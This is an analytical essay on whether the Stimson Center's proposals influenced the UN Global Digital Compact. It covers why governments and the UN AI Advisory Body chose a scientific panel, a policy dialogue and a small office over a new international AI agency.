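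Official credit for Stimson is also missing. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* reports that when the ambassadors presented the first draft, Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden thanked member states and stakeholders for their "rich contributions" without singling anyone out. This is weak evidence against Stimson, because diplomats seldom say which think tank gave them an idea, and a private conversation may leave no record. But without official credit, anyone who claims influence has to rely on the dates and the wording, which fit other sources better.

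The clearest borrowing was by Stimson's program, which dropped its own proposed panel in favor of the one in the UN's Compact. Global Issues' *Embracing the Innovation Imperative* (2025) recalls that the FIC's 2024 edition called for an "International Scientific Panel on AI", the name used in the Compact's first draft, and proposed that it go beyond what the Compact provided. Stimson probably added a little to the general support for a panel, but the negotiators would almost certainly have included one anyway.

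### Why governments did not propose an agency

None of the drafts included the AI agency that Stimson proposed. OpenAI's founders and Guterres had backed the idea earlier in 2023, so it did not originate with Stimson.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but it did not commit itself to an agency that would audit companies. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus. The United States led the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution created a new institution.

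Groups of states also objected to the cost of new bodies. Governments that wanted even a coordinating office to be "lean" were unlikely to pay for inspectors and auditors.

Some experts also opposed a single agency on principle. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that AI raises such different problems in different fields that one organisation could not deal with them all, and that it would also have to manage rivalries among its members. He would prefer existing UN agencies to start AI programmes in their own fields. This objection applies well to Stimson's plan, which by June 2024 gave one body responsibilities from company safeguards to trade rules and green computing.

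The AI Advisory Body was cautious. Ponzio and colleagues acknowledge that its interim report didn't propose a new institution, but they thought the report's seven functions offered a framework for a flexible approach. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024, three days before leaders adopted the Compact. It recommended, among other things, a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat and a network for building AI skills. Speakers also presented the network at a UN event just before the summit, according to Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)*.

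The Advisory Body considered an international agency but decided not to recommend one at that stage. It reasoned that governments might need a stronger institution if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included AI systems that nobody could control, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. The Advisory Body accepted that if the world waited for such a threat, it could respond too late. It relied on the panel and the dialogue to give governments enough warning, and left them to decide whether to begin formal talks.

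This is a reasonable argument for starting small, but it depends on the panel seeing dangers early and on governments then acting quickly. Ponzio and his co-authors could fairly reply that an agency takes years to build, so governments should begin before they need it. But the Advisory Body had in mind an institution that could verify compliance and enforce rules. Stimson's proposed agency would not have met that need because it had no enforcement powers.
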